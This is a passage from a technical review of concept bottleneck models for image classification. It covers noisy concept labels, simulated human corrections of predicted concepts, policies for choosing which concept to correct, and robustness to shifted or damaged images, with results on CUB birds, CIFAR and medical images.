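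The label predictor also depended on the susceptible concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model were all susceptible. An average over all 112 concepts hides this because the many concepts that are not susceptible contribute little to the prediction.

Flipping species labels instead did much less harm. The researchers suggest that a single linear layer has too little capacity to memorise wrong species labels, whereas the much larger concept predictor can fit wrong concept labels.

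The near-total collapse seems specific to the basic model. With 40 per cent of the concept labels flipped, a CEM still identified 54.5 per cent of the birds, an autoregressive CBM 53.9 per cent and a stochastic CBM 56.4 per cent.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss instead of the architecture. The method samples a set of concept values from the model and treats the dataset's labels as preferable to the sample, without assuming that the labels are correct. The model learns only from concepts where the sample and the labels differ.

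Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to a concept's labelled value. The usual loss adjusts the concept's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The new loss, on average, adjusts it by an amount proportional to $(1-p)^2$, which is never larger. If the model is undecided, with $p = 0.5$, a wrong label has half its usual effect.

Penaloza and colleagues proved that noise changes the new loss's updates less. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the new loss also makes smaller updates on correct labels. The main evidence for the new loss comes from the experiments.

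One test flipped a larger share of CUB's labels where the annotators had been less certain, from 10 per cent at the highest certainty to 40 per cent at the lowest.

| Model and loss | Species accuracy, original labels | Species accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, usual loss | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| CBM, new loss | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| CEM, usual loss | 80.0% | 70.4% |
| CEM, new loss | 80.7% | 75.7% |

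The new loss helped both models, even on the original labels. Those labels are also noisy, since random cropping during training can cut a labelled part out of the picture. On the face dataset CelebA, however, the new loss slightly lowered the concept AUC.

The ordinary CBM lost only two points here, far less than in Park and colleagues' experiments, where flipping 10 per cent of the labels led to a loss of 16.6 points. Penaloza and colleagues trained their models jointly, so correct species labels also shaped the concept scores, which may have limited the damage. The CEM lost almost ten points, although it had lost less than the CBM when the flips were purely random. The harm from mislabelling therefore depends on the number and pattern of the mistakes and on the training method.

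### Synthetic tasks with a known rule

In real photo datasets, nobody knows exactly how noisy the labels are or which concepts are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues found 123 papers on CBMs since 2020, 72 of which used CUB, a dataset with both problems. They built synthetic datasets so they could change one property at a time.

In one task, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A known rule determines the type from features such as foot shape. The feet come in ten styles, five pointed and five flat, but the training pictures show only six. The experimenters compared two concept lists. One list contains the concepts in the rule, including whether the feet are pointed. The other contains concepts an annotator might write down after looking at the training pictures, including a separate concept for each of the six foot styles.

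| Concept list | CBM | CBM with corrected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |

A standard classifier reached 88 per cent accuracy. With the right concepts, the CBM was less accurate than the classifier only because it predicted some concepts wrongly, and it became more accurate once these were corrected. With the annotator's list, it remained less accurate even after correction. About 40 per cent of the test robots had a foot style that was missing from the training pictures, and the model had no way to represent their feet. After correction, it classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the rest.

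Skirzyński and colleagues tested three models that pass extra image information to the label predictor, and none beat the standard classifier with the annotator's list. The CEM's vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that its label predictor had not learned to use. Learning the incomplete concepts harmed another design, the energy-based CBM, which became about eight points more accurate when the researchers removed the concept terms from its loss.

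Label quality also mattered. Accuracy fell from 77.6 to 71.9 per cent when CLIP's labels replaced the true labels for the annotator's list. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers used a Label-free CBM for the CLIP labels.

The robot example also shows that a model's accuracy before correction can hide a wrong mapping from concepts to labels when a concept is often misread. Under the true rule, having knees counts against one of the two robot types, but knees are so hard to see that the concept predictor only guesses at them. The researchers forbade the label predictor from giving knees a negative weight, which in practice made it ignore them. The CBM became more accurate in ordinary use because it no longer relied on those guesses. But correcting the concepts then raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model.

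The Sudoku task has a stricter rule, because a board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true. One mistaken concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid. With independent mistakes at rate $\epsilon$ and $m$ concepts, the probability of misjudging a valid board is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^m,$$

which grows with every added concept. When the researchers blurred the images, concept accuracy fell by only five points, from 97.5 to 92.3 per cent. The share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25 to 59 per cent.

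The CBM's mapping from concepts to labels was also faulty. Given the true concepts of a board that broke two of the rules, its label predictor gave an average probability of 0.89 that the board was valid. A weighted sum can express the correct rule, so the error came from the learned weights rather than the concepts.

Even so, the CBM did far better than a standard classifier on this task. The models could abstain, with a target of 99 per cent accuracy on the boards they did classify. On clear images, the CBM classified 80 per cent of the boards and the standard classifier 3 per cent. The CBM had more help, including a trained digit reader and a label for each row, column and block. The standard classifier had to learn the whole rule from fewer than 1,000 boards marked valid or invalid.

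Skirzyński and colleagues expect such findings to carry over to real tasks with the same structure, such as checking that a form is complete. They caution that the accuracies may be higher than on real data.

### Which birds each model gets wrong

Comparisons of CBMs with standard classifiers usually report one average per model. Few studies appear to compare the models' errors by species or by image, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of model misclassify the same birds.

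Average error rates are not enough to tell whether a CBM and a standard classifier fail on the same photographs. In the original comparison on CUB, the joint CBM misidentified 19.9 per cent of the photographs and the standard classifier 17.5 per cent. If the CBM failed on every photograph that the standard classifier misidentified, the bottleneck would only add errors, and the two models would differ in correctness on 2.4 per cent of the test set. If they never failed on the same photograph, the bottleneck would replace one set of errors with another, and they would differ on 37.4 per cent.

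*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) includes a table of which species a CBM confuses with which. The model was 80.0 per cent accurate on CUB, and many of its mistakes were between similar species, including the seven vireos, a group of small songbirds. There is no matching table for a standard classifier, so it is unclear whether the vireos are hard for any model or the concepts fail to capture what separates them.

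## Simulated corrections of wrong concepts

A person who notices that a CBM has predicted the wrong size for a bird can enter the right size and have the model predict the species again. Most studies of such interventions replace the person with an oracle, a program that looks up the true concept value in the dataset. With a perfect oracle, a CBM that is initially less accurate than a standard classifier can become more accurate after a few corrections. Corrections help less, and can reduce accuracy, if the label predictor relies on leakage or some of the corrections are wrong. On CUB, the class-level labels also make corrections look more useful than they would be if a person made them from the photograph.

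### One correction, step by step

Suppose a CBM with a linear label predictor receives a photograph of a raven and predicts "crow". The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure comes from Koh and colleagues.

1. The experimenter chooses a group of related concepts to correct, in this case size, which contains "medium" and "large".
2. The oracle looks up the raven's size, which is large.
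3. The software replaces the logit for "large" with the 95th percentile of its values on the training images, and the logit for "medium" with the 5th percentile of its own.
4. The label predictor recomputes the total for each species.

For the crow, let the weights be 0.8 on "medium" and −0.6 on "large", and for the raven −0.7 and 0.9. All the other concepts together contribute 4.0 to the crow and 4.2 to the raven. With predicted logits of 1.5 for "medium" and −1.0 for "large", the crow's total is

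$$4.0 + 0.8 \times 1.5 + (-0.6) \times (-1.0) = 5.8.$$

| | "Medium" | "Large" | Crow total | Raven total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.5 | −1.0 | 5.8 | 2.25 |
| After correction | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 8.1 |

The prediction changes to "raven". Correcting the wing colour would have had much less effect. Both birds have black wings, so their totals would have changed by similar amounts.

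The percentile rule is crude for rare concepts. Some of CUB's concepts belong to only ten of the 200 species, so they are present in about 5 per cent of the photographs. Even if the model ranks every photograph correctly, the 95th percentile falls at the boundary between "present" and "absent", so the corrected score is no higher than that of the lowest-scoring photograph in which the concept is present.

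### The first results

On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the ten concepts in a fixed order they had chosen using validation images. Correcting two concepts reduced the error (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. That improvement is several times the gap between the best CBMs and the standard classifier before any correction.

Most of the "true" values in this test came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus of several. Koh and colleagues see this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they say only careful studies with people could show this.

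Bird photographs needed more corrections. The experimenters corrected concept groups in random order and had to correct several to produce a large gain, probably because many groups were irrelevant to the photograph. They skipped any concept that the dataset marked as not visible.

Independently trained models gained the most from corrections on both tasks. On x-rays, the independent CBM was slightly worse than the other two before any correction and better than both once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what the corrections supply. The label predictors of the other two were trained on predicted values, whose distribution can differ, so each correction moved the input further from their training data.

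This mismatch can cancel the benefit. A joint x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, whose scores matched the concepts poorly, made slightly worse predictions when the oracle supplied the true concept values.

Corrections helped a joint bird model more when it passed probabilities to the label predictor instead of the usual logits, although that version made more mistakes before correction. A wrong probability can be set to 0 or 1, so the experimenters did not need the percentile rule.

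For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections on x-rays helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer rather than a small neural network, though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. This also happened with independent training, where the label predictor is trained on true concept values, so the mismatch cannot fully explain it. Koh and colleagues conclude that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

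### When a correction erases useful information

Skirzyński and colleagues found a more severe form of the problem in their task with cartoon robots, where the standard classifier reached 88 per cent accuracy. They tested CBMs with five concept lists and used a perfect oracle to correct the concepts. The last column shows the results after the oracle corrected every concept the model was uncertain about.

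| Concept list and source of labels | No correction | Up to one | All uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule, true labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Annotator's list, true labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotator's list, CLIP's labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

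When the model had the right concepts and labels, one correction per robot achieved nearly all of the possible gain in accuracy. Correcting concepts to their true values made the model less accurate with each of the three automated concept lists, and in one case left it barely better than guessing between the two types of robot.

To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's concept scores with its own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. This changed no yes-or-no answer, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The harm therefore came from losing the graded scores, whose exact values carried leaked information about the label. With the two human-style lists, true values helped every model more than its own rounded answers did.

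Park reports the same contrast on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. After 50 corrections in random order, the accuracy of a Label-free CBM fell from 86.7 to 77.8 per cent, while that of a hard CBM rose from 86.8 to 89.3. A hard CBM has no graded scores for a correction to erase. This test used CLIP's labels as the "true" values, so they may have been wrong.

### Which concept to correct first

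A person will not check all 112 concepts for each bird, so the order matters. A common policy starts with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, regardless of whether correcting it would affect the label. If the predicted probability of black legs is near 0.5 but all the likely species have black legs, correcting that concept will not help tell them apart.

Another policy picks the concept with the highest expected information gain,

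$$H(Y \mid x) - \sum_{v \in \{0,1\}} p(c_j = v \mid x)\, H(Y \mid x, c_j = v),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the label prediction, a measure of how undecided the model is. The formula compares the model's present uncertainty with what would remain, on average, after an answer about concept $j$.

Park tried these policies on several models. The table shows the label accuracy of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together, after five corrections.

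| Policy | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Random order | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Most uncertain first | 87.9% | 71.4% |
| Highest information gain | 84.4% | 78.7% |

On CUB, asking about the most uncertain concepts produced almost three times the gain of asking about random ones. On CIFAR-10, choosing concepts by information gain worked much better than choosing them by uncertainty, and random corrections lowered accuracy. No single policy is best for every dataset, and correcting concepts at random, as Koh and colleagues did with birds, may understate how much well-chosen corrections can help.

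*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares correcting single concepts with correcting whole groups on CUB. Correcting single concepts generally worked better, except when the order was random. Correcting a group may still take less effort for a person who can name a wing's colour in one answer. The paper also found that sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of photographs, so that difficult ones receive more than easy ones, helps or at least does no harm.

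A policy based on uncertainty works only if the model's probabilities reflect how often it is wrong, which may be why a change in training can improve corrections. Penaloza and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concepts first in models trained with their loss for noisy concept labels. On CUB, their CBMs and CEMs responded better to corrections than probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept as a distribution to capture uncertainty. On the animal dataset AwA2, the probabilistic models overtook them after about eight corrections.

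### Training a model to use corrections

If label predictors fail because they have never seen corrected values, the obvious remedy is to show them some during training. CEMs already do this through RandInt. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a more general method, which adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c));\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer's output after someone has corrected every concept, so the term measures the label error that remains. As its weight grows, the objective approaches independent training. He notes that IntCEM, a version of the CEM designed for interventions, already uses a similar loss. Adding the term to a CEM lengthened training by about 10 per cent.

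He tested the method on CUB with only 22 concepts, too few to identify the species reliably. Without the extra term, corrections hardly improved joint CBMs that pass on logits, CEMs trained without RandInt, or a hybrid model with 500 unnamed values beside the 22 concepts. All three improved when corrected after the term was added to their training.

The hybrid model was also more accurate than an independent CBM before any correction, at 73.3 against 47.6 per cent. After several corrections, it identified more birds than the independent CBM did with all 22 concepts corrected. Corrections can therefore work despite leakage. The unnamed values can supply information that the concepts omit, as long as a correction leaves those values unchanged and the label predictor has learned to use them together with the concepts.

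A further experiment makes this success harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network and overwrote 22 neurons near its output with true concept values during training, without teaching it to predict the concepts. This network also became correctable. Its neurons predicted the concepts with a mean AUC of 81 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing and 94 for the hybrid model. A network can therefore learn to use 22 supplied facts about a bird while detecting them only moderately well itself, so improvement after corrections is weak evidence that a model's own concept predictions are good.

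The opposite failure occurs when the values used for corrections are learned only from the concept detector. In the probabilistic CBM that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, a correction swaps in a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and the model learns these vectors by matching them to its detector's output. If the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two vectors end up almost identical and the correction changes almost nothing. In a version of the robot task where one type made up 87.5 per cent of the robots, this model predicted the common type every time. Supplying one correct concept value per robot left its accuracy at 87.5 per cent, but raised a plain CBM's accuracy from 83.9 to 95.2 per cent.

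### Spreading a correction to related concepts

In a basic CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though confirming a black crown also makes a black throat more likely.

A stochastic CBM uses the correlations between concept logits to pass this information on. If the corrected concepts $S$ have mean logits $\mu_S$ and the correction sets them to $\hat\eta_S$, the mean logits of the remaining concepts $R$ become

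$$\mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\hat\eta_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the logits for "black crown" and "black throat" each have variance 4 and their covariance is 3. Raising the crown's logit from −1 to 3 raises the throat's by $\tfrac34 \times 4 = 3$.

The value $\hat\eta_S$ is a weak point because the observer reports only "present" or "absent", and the model has to choose a logit to represent that answer. Park argues that this choice can push the logit of a very uncertain concept too far and move other concepts in the wrong direction. In Park's tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stochastic CBMs lost accuracy over the first few corrections.

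His latent class CBM avoids the problem, because a correction changes only how likely each typical combination of concepts, or profile, is. If $\pi_m(x)$ is the probability of profile $m$ before the correction, and $L_m$ is the probability of the corrected values under that profile, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi_m(x, c_S) = \frac{\pi_m(x)\,L_m}{\sum_l \pi_l(x)\,L_l}.$$

For example, suppose the dark profile has probability 0.4 and the pale profile 0.6. The probability of a black crown is 0.9 under the dark profile and 0.1 under the pale one, and the probability of a black throat is 0.9 under the dark profile and 0.2 under the pale one. Before correction, the model gives a black throat a probability of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. After a person confirms the black crown, the probability of the dark profile rises to $0.36/0.42 = 0.86$, and the probability of a black throat rises to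 0.80.

For the November 2026 results on CUB, Park corrected the most uncertain concepts first. The last column gives the average accuracy over the whole curve, from no concepts corrected to all 112.

| Model | No corrections | After five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

All three averages are high because every model is close to 100 per cent for most of the curve. The middle column is more relevant to a user who will make only a few corrections, and there the latent class model leads by nine points. The latent class model also updates quickly. Revealing ten concepts for 512 images took it 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with about a second for the stochastic CBM. Adding profiles to a CEM raised its curve average from 87.5 to 99.3 per cent, although this CEM had been trained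 without RandInt.

The lead is much smaller on other data. On CIFAR-10, the latent class model averaged 84.5 per cent, the stochastic CBM 83.0 and the hard CBM 81.9. CUB suits the method unusually well because its class-level labels contain only 200 different concept vectors. The bird model that Park examines has 200 profiles, as many as there are species. Some profiles cover several similar birds, but confirming a concept can generally narrow down the species almost directly.

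### Making a standard classifier correctable

Koh and colleagues had argued that nobody knows how to change one concept inside a standard classifier. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a method that needs concept labels only for a small validation set. They first train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the network's internal values $z$. When a user supplies concept values $c'$, the method searches for new internal values that agree with them and stay close to the old ones:

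$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z);\, c'\big) + \|\tilde z - z\|.$$

The rest of the network then computes the label from $z'$.

The edit isolates a concept less cleanly than a bottleneck does. If a linear probe scores concept $j$ as $w_j \cdot z$, the smallest change to $z$ that raises this score by $\delta$ is $\delta\, w_j / \|w_j\|^2$, which shifts the score of any other concept $k$ by $\delta\,(w_k \cdot w_j)/\|w_j\|^2$. If the probe uses similar features for "black wings" and "black tail", an edit that raises the score for "black wings" will also raise the score for "black tail" unless the user fixes that value too.

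The network also may not use the features that the probe reads, so Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the later layers to predict the label from edited values. This resembles Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term but does not change the earlier layers.

On AwA2, corrections improved even the unmodified classifier, and the fine-tuned classifier outperformed the CBMs. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first again worked better than correcting concepts in random order. On artificial data that exactly followed the structure of a CBM, corrections helped a CBM much more than an unmodified classifier, and fine-tuning removed most of this difference. When the concept list was incomplete, the standard classifier still outperformed the CBM, and fine-tuning made it more responsive to corrections without removing that advantage.

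In a harder test on chest x-rays, the task was to tell whether an image shows any finding, and the concepts were 13 specific attributes, such as a fracture. Corrections did not help the original classifier. After fine-tuning, it improved with corrections and outperformed the CBM. Before any correction, the fine-tuned classifier's AUC for the label was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original classifier and 0.765 for the CBM. A doctor who has entered all 13 attributes has largely answered the question already, so only the results with a few attributes entered have practical value.

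These results weaken the claim that correction requires a bottleneck. They also show that an accurate standard classifier is not automatically correctable, at least on difficult medical images.

### How CUB's labels flatter the results

Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic because the oracle never makes a mistake and assumes that all birds of a species share the same concepts. Under the second assumption, the oracle takes its answers from a table that lists concepts by species, so they describe the species rather than the photograph.

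Telling 200 equally common species apart takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and it provides only 0.47 bits on average if the question is about a concept found in one species in ten. In principle, eight ideal questions could identify the species without a photograph. A model that has already narrowed the choice to a few similar birds needs far fewer questions.

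The same table would let a developer correct a standard classifier that has no concept layer. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to crow and 0.3 to raven, and the oracle reports that the bird is large. The developer can rule out every species that the table lists as another size and rescale the remaining probabilities, which makes raven the most likely answer. Most of the CUB studies above correct only CBMs, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the bottleneck.

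Tests with instance-level labels, such as those on knee x-rays, avoid this problem, and corrections still help in some of them. Skirzyński and colleagues found that corrections raised accuracy by about 15 points on the skin photographs of Derm7pt and by 31 points on 25 CUB species. The corrected model still misidentified 29 per cent of those birds, whereas supplying true class-level concepts removes nearly all errors.

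When classifying all 200 species, instance-level corrections could even reduce accuracy. The joint CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on instance-level labels was about 20 points more accurate than their best classifier that used only the true concepts. Correcting all 112 concepts would give the CBM's label predictor only the true values, so the CBM's accuracy would fall by a similar amount unless its label predictor used them better than that classifier did. None of these studies includes that experiment.

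Saralajew and colleagues describe a related risk for real users. If the score for "curved beak" responds to general signs of the species, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new value describes only the beak, but the label predictor still treats it as evidence about the species. The correction's effect on the label then doesn't reflect the person's judgement.

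### When the corrector is wrong

Correcting a concept reduces errors, on average, only if the corrector is more accurate than the model on that concept. A model that predicts 95 per cent of CUB's 112 concepts correctly makes between five and six mistakes per photograph. If someone with 80 per cent accuracy replaced all 112 predictions with their own answers, there would be about 22 mistakes. The same person could still help with the few concepts on which the model is close to guessing.

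In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80 per cent of the time. When the CBM used the concepts in the true rule, its accuracy rose from 84.5 per cent to 88.6 per cent after one correction, just above the standard classifier's 88 per cent. It fell back to 86.0 per cent when the expert corrected every uncertain concept.

The benefit of corrections depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong, as well as how many. A language model that looked at the pictures was also right about 80 per cent of the time, but its corrections slightly lowered the CBM's accuracy, to 83.9 per cent after one correction and 83.6 per cent after all of them. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and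 kept all the others, the benefit switched from the expert's corrections to the language model's.

Park simulated careless users on CUB by flipping a share of the oracle's answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole correction curve.

| Model | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 96.0% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 98.0% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
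| Latent class CBM, trusting every answer | 99.3% | 95.9% | 82.3% |
| Latent class CBM, allowing for errors | – | 97.4% | 93.7% |

When one answer in five is wrong, the first three models perform about equally, and spreading corrections no longer gives an advantage. The model in the last row uses a slightly modified Bayesian update. If a user errs with probability $\varepsilon$, and a profile gives a concept the probability $p$, the update sets the probability of the answer "present" to $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. An answer that conflicts with the others then has little effect on the profiles. This method requires the error rate, which was known in this test.

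Softening the answers is not a safe substitute. Park also gave the hard CBM 0.9 instead of 1, and 0.1 instead of 0, to reflect a 10 per cent error rate, and its average dropped from 92.9 to 83.4 per cent. If the label predictor has learned only from 0s and 1s, an unsure person could therefore do more damage by entering an honest probability than by guessing.

An error rate of 20 per cent is plausible for CUB. The instance-level labels disagree with the class-level table on about 18 per cent of image–concept pairs, so a user who answered exactly as the original annotator did would contradict the table at that rate. However, Park's random errors may be easier for a model to discount than real disagreements, which have systematic causes such as hidden tails and differences between males and females.

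Even perfect answers take time. For their Sudoku task, in which a model may leave difficult boards to a person, Skirzyński and colleagues subtract the cost of checking from the benefit:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of concepts checked}.$$

On clear images, with a target of 99 per cent accuracy, the CBM saved 79.8 per cent of the work with no checks and 81.9 per cent with up to three checks on each undecided board. Checking all 27 concepts on each undecided board reduced the saving to 74.5 per cent, because 42 per cent of these boards stayed undecided even with every concept correct. On blurred images, where the model got more concepts wrong, a limit of eight checks saved the most work, about 12 percentage points more than no checks.

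## Shifted images and lasting edits to the model

Most of the experiments above used training and test images from the same source. In practice, a model may receive a photograph of a bird in an unfamiliar place, an x-ray from another hospital or a blurred image. CBMs have sometimes kept much more of their accuracy than standard classifiers when the training data contained a misleading cue. They showed no such advantage when researchers damaged the images with noise or blur, and in some designs corrections also stop working well on such images.

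### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test how much their models depended on the background. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. They gave each species its own randomly chosen kind of place for training, then shuffled the pairs for the test. For example, all robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

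| Model | Wrong species, ordinary CUB | Wrong species, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The standard classifier was the most accurate model on the original images and the least accurate on the shifted ones. Koh and colleagues explain this by how backgrounds were paired with species and concepts in training. Each species had only one kind of background, so a standard classifier could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. At least ten species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept predictor's training images showed it on at least ten kinds of background, and no single background reliably indicated it.

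This protection was only partial, as the CBMs still misidentified almost half of the birds. They also got about 7 per cent of the concepts wrong, or eight per photograph, compared with fewer than four on ordinary CUB. The pasted birds may have been harder to recognise. The concept predictors may also have used the backgrounds, because in training each species had its own background and a fixed list of concepts.

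Koh and colleagues call this a "toy experiment" and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The concepts must be less closely linked to the misleading cue than the label is. For example, if every species with webbed feet appeared on water, a concept predictor could learn to detect water instead of feet. The published comparison omits the multitask network, which learns from concept labels without a bottleneck, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

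### Medical images with a misleading cue

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) created ten similar tests from chest x-rays and images of skin lesions. In each training set, the two diagnoses came from different groups of patients. For example, all the positive images might come from men and all the negative ones from women. The test set reversed the pairing. Other tests used age, race, skin colour, body position or hospital as the misleading factor.

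When the misleading factor was the source of the x-rays, a standard classifier made by fine-tuning a vision transformer, a common type of image network, learned to recognise the source instead of the disease. It scored 99.9 per cent on images that followed the training pattern and 0.1 per cent on images that reversed it.

Yang and colleagues designed a CBM called KnoBo to avoid this:

1. A language model reads passages from medical literature and writes 150 questions about visible signs, such as whether an x-ray shows ground-glass opacity.
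2. Another language model reads the reports that accompany a separate, large collection of x-rays and records the answer to each question. For skin images, which lacked reports, an AI model wrote captions. A simple classifier then learns to detect each sign.
3. A linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the detected signs. A training penalty pushes each weight towards the sign, positive or negative, that a language model considers medically plausible.

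With $N$ diagnoses, $N_C$ concepts and weights $W$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N N_C}\,\|\tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}}\|_1,$$

where every entry of $W_{\text{prior}}$ is 1 or −1. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the weights into the range between those values.

The table gives the average accuracy over five x-ray tests and five skin tests. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | X-rays, training pattern | X-rays, reversed | Skin, training pattern | Skin, reversed |
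|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| Vision transformer trained on KnoBo's concept data | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.9% | 51.4% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

A concept layer alone did not prevent a model from relying on the misleading factor. The post-hoc CBM used KnoBo's list of concepts, but its side channel let it rely on that factor almost exactly as the linear probe did. LaBo chose its concepts using the biased training images. KnoBo learned to detect its concepts from separate images that lacked the artificial link between diagnosis and group.

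Much of KnoBo's advantage came from those extra images and their text. The third model in the table learned from the same concept data but had no bottleneck. It achieved about nine tenths of KnoBo's gain over the fine-tuned transformer on reversed x-rays, and half on reversed skin images.

The misleading factors still affected KnoBo's accuracy. On reversed x-rays, it scored 38.8 per cent when the factor was age and 45.3 per cent when it was the patient's position, both worse than guessing. Across ten datasets without an artificial link, it averaged 73.1 per cent on x-rays, compared with 70.2 for the fine-tuned transformer and 73.8 for the linear probe. On skin images, it averaged 78.1 per cent, about six points below the transformer.

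### Noisy and blurred images

Damaged images are a different problem, because the training data need not contain any misleading cue. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three CBMs built on the same CLIP image encoder: a Label-free CBM, a post-hoc CBM and DCBM, whose concepts are groups of similar image regions. They trained the models on clean images, then applied ten kinds of damage, including noise, fog and missing pixels, to the test images.

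On the most severely damaged images, accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78 per cent to 16–29 per cent. The explanations changed even more, with a different concept scoring highest in 89 to 100 per cent of the photographs, depending on the model. A linear probe on the same encoder was more accurate than all three CBMs on both clean and damaged images.

Damage to an image changes its CLIP vector before the model computes any concepts, so the bottleneck cannot filter it out. Rescaling the concept scores can then magnify the change. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered DCBM's top concept score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model rescales each score by dividing its distance from its average by its usual spread, which here was only 0.00003. The rescaled score therefore fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret.

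Zhang and colleagues compared each concept's scores on clean and damaged training images, removed the concepts with the least stable scores, and retrained the label predictor on clean images. At medium severity of damage, this raised accuracy by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB and by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never raised accuracy.

### When corrections stop helping

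Corrections might be most useful on shifted images, because a person can often still recognise a bird's features in a noisy photograph. Results from medicine are mixed. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) states that corrections on shifted medical images often require specialist knowledge and do not improve accuracy consistently across datasets. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that targeted corrections improved accuracy and F1 on ovarian ultrasound scans that differed from the training data.

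A model's design can determine whether corrections work. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied CEMs and other designs that pass extra image information to the label predictor. A CEM computes its concept vectors from the photograph, so noise can distort them, and the distortion remains after a correction, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning. A plain CBM that passes on probabilities avoids this because a correction replaces the probability with a fixed 0 or 1.

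They tested this on CUB by changing up to 10 per cent of the colour values in each photograph to their maximum or minimum. They then corrected random groups of concepts.

| Model and photographs | No corrections | 20% of groups | 40% of groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM, clean | 71.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| Plain CBM, noisy | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel, clean | 71.8% | 76.3% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
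| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel, noisy | 4.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% | 50.3% |

By the time the plain CBM reaches its final score of 98 per cent, every concept value comes from CUB's class-level table, so the score is not evidence that the model can interpret noisy photographs. The results after partial correction are more informative, and the plain CBM also improved much faster there.

The extra information is still valuable on clean images when the concept list is incomplete. With only a quarter of CUB's concepts, the plain CBM reached 56.5 per cent and the CEM 74.4 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore proposed MixCEM, which reduces the extra information when the model is uncertain. It represents each concept by

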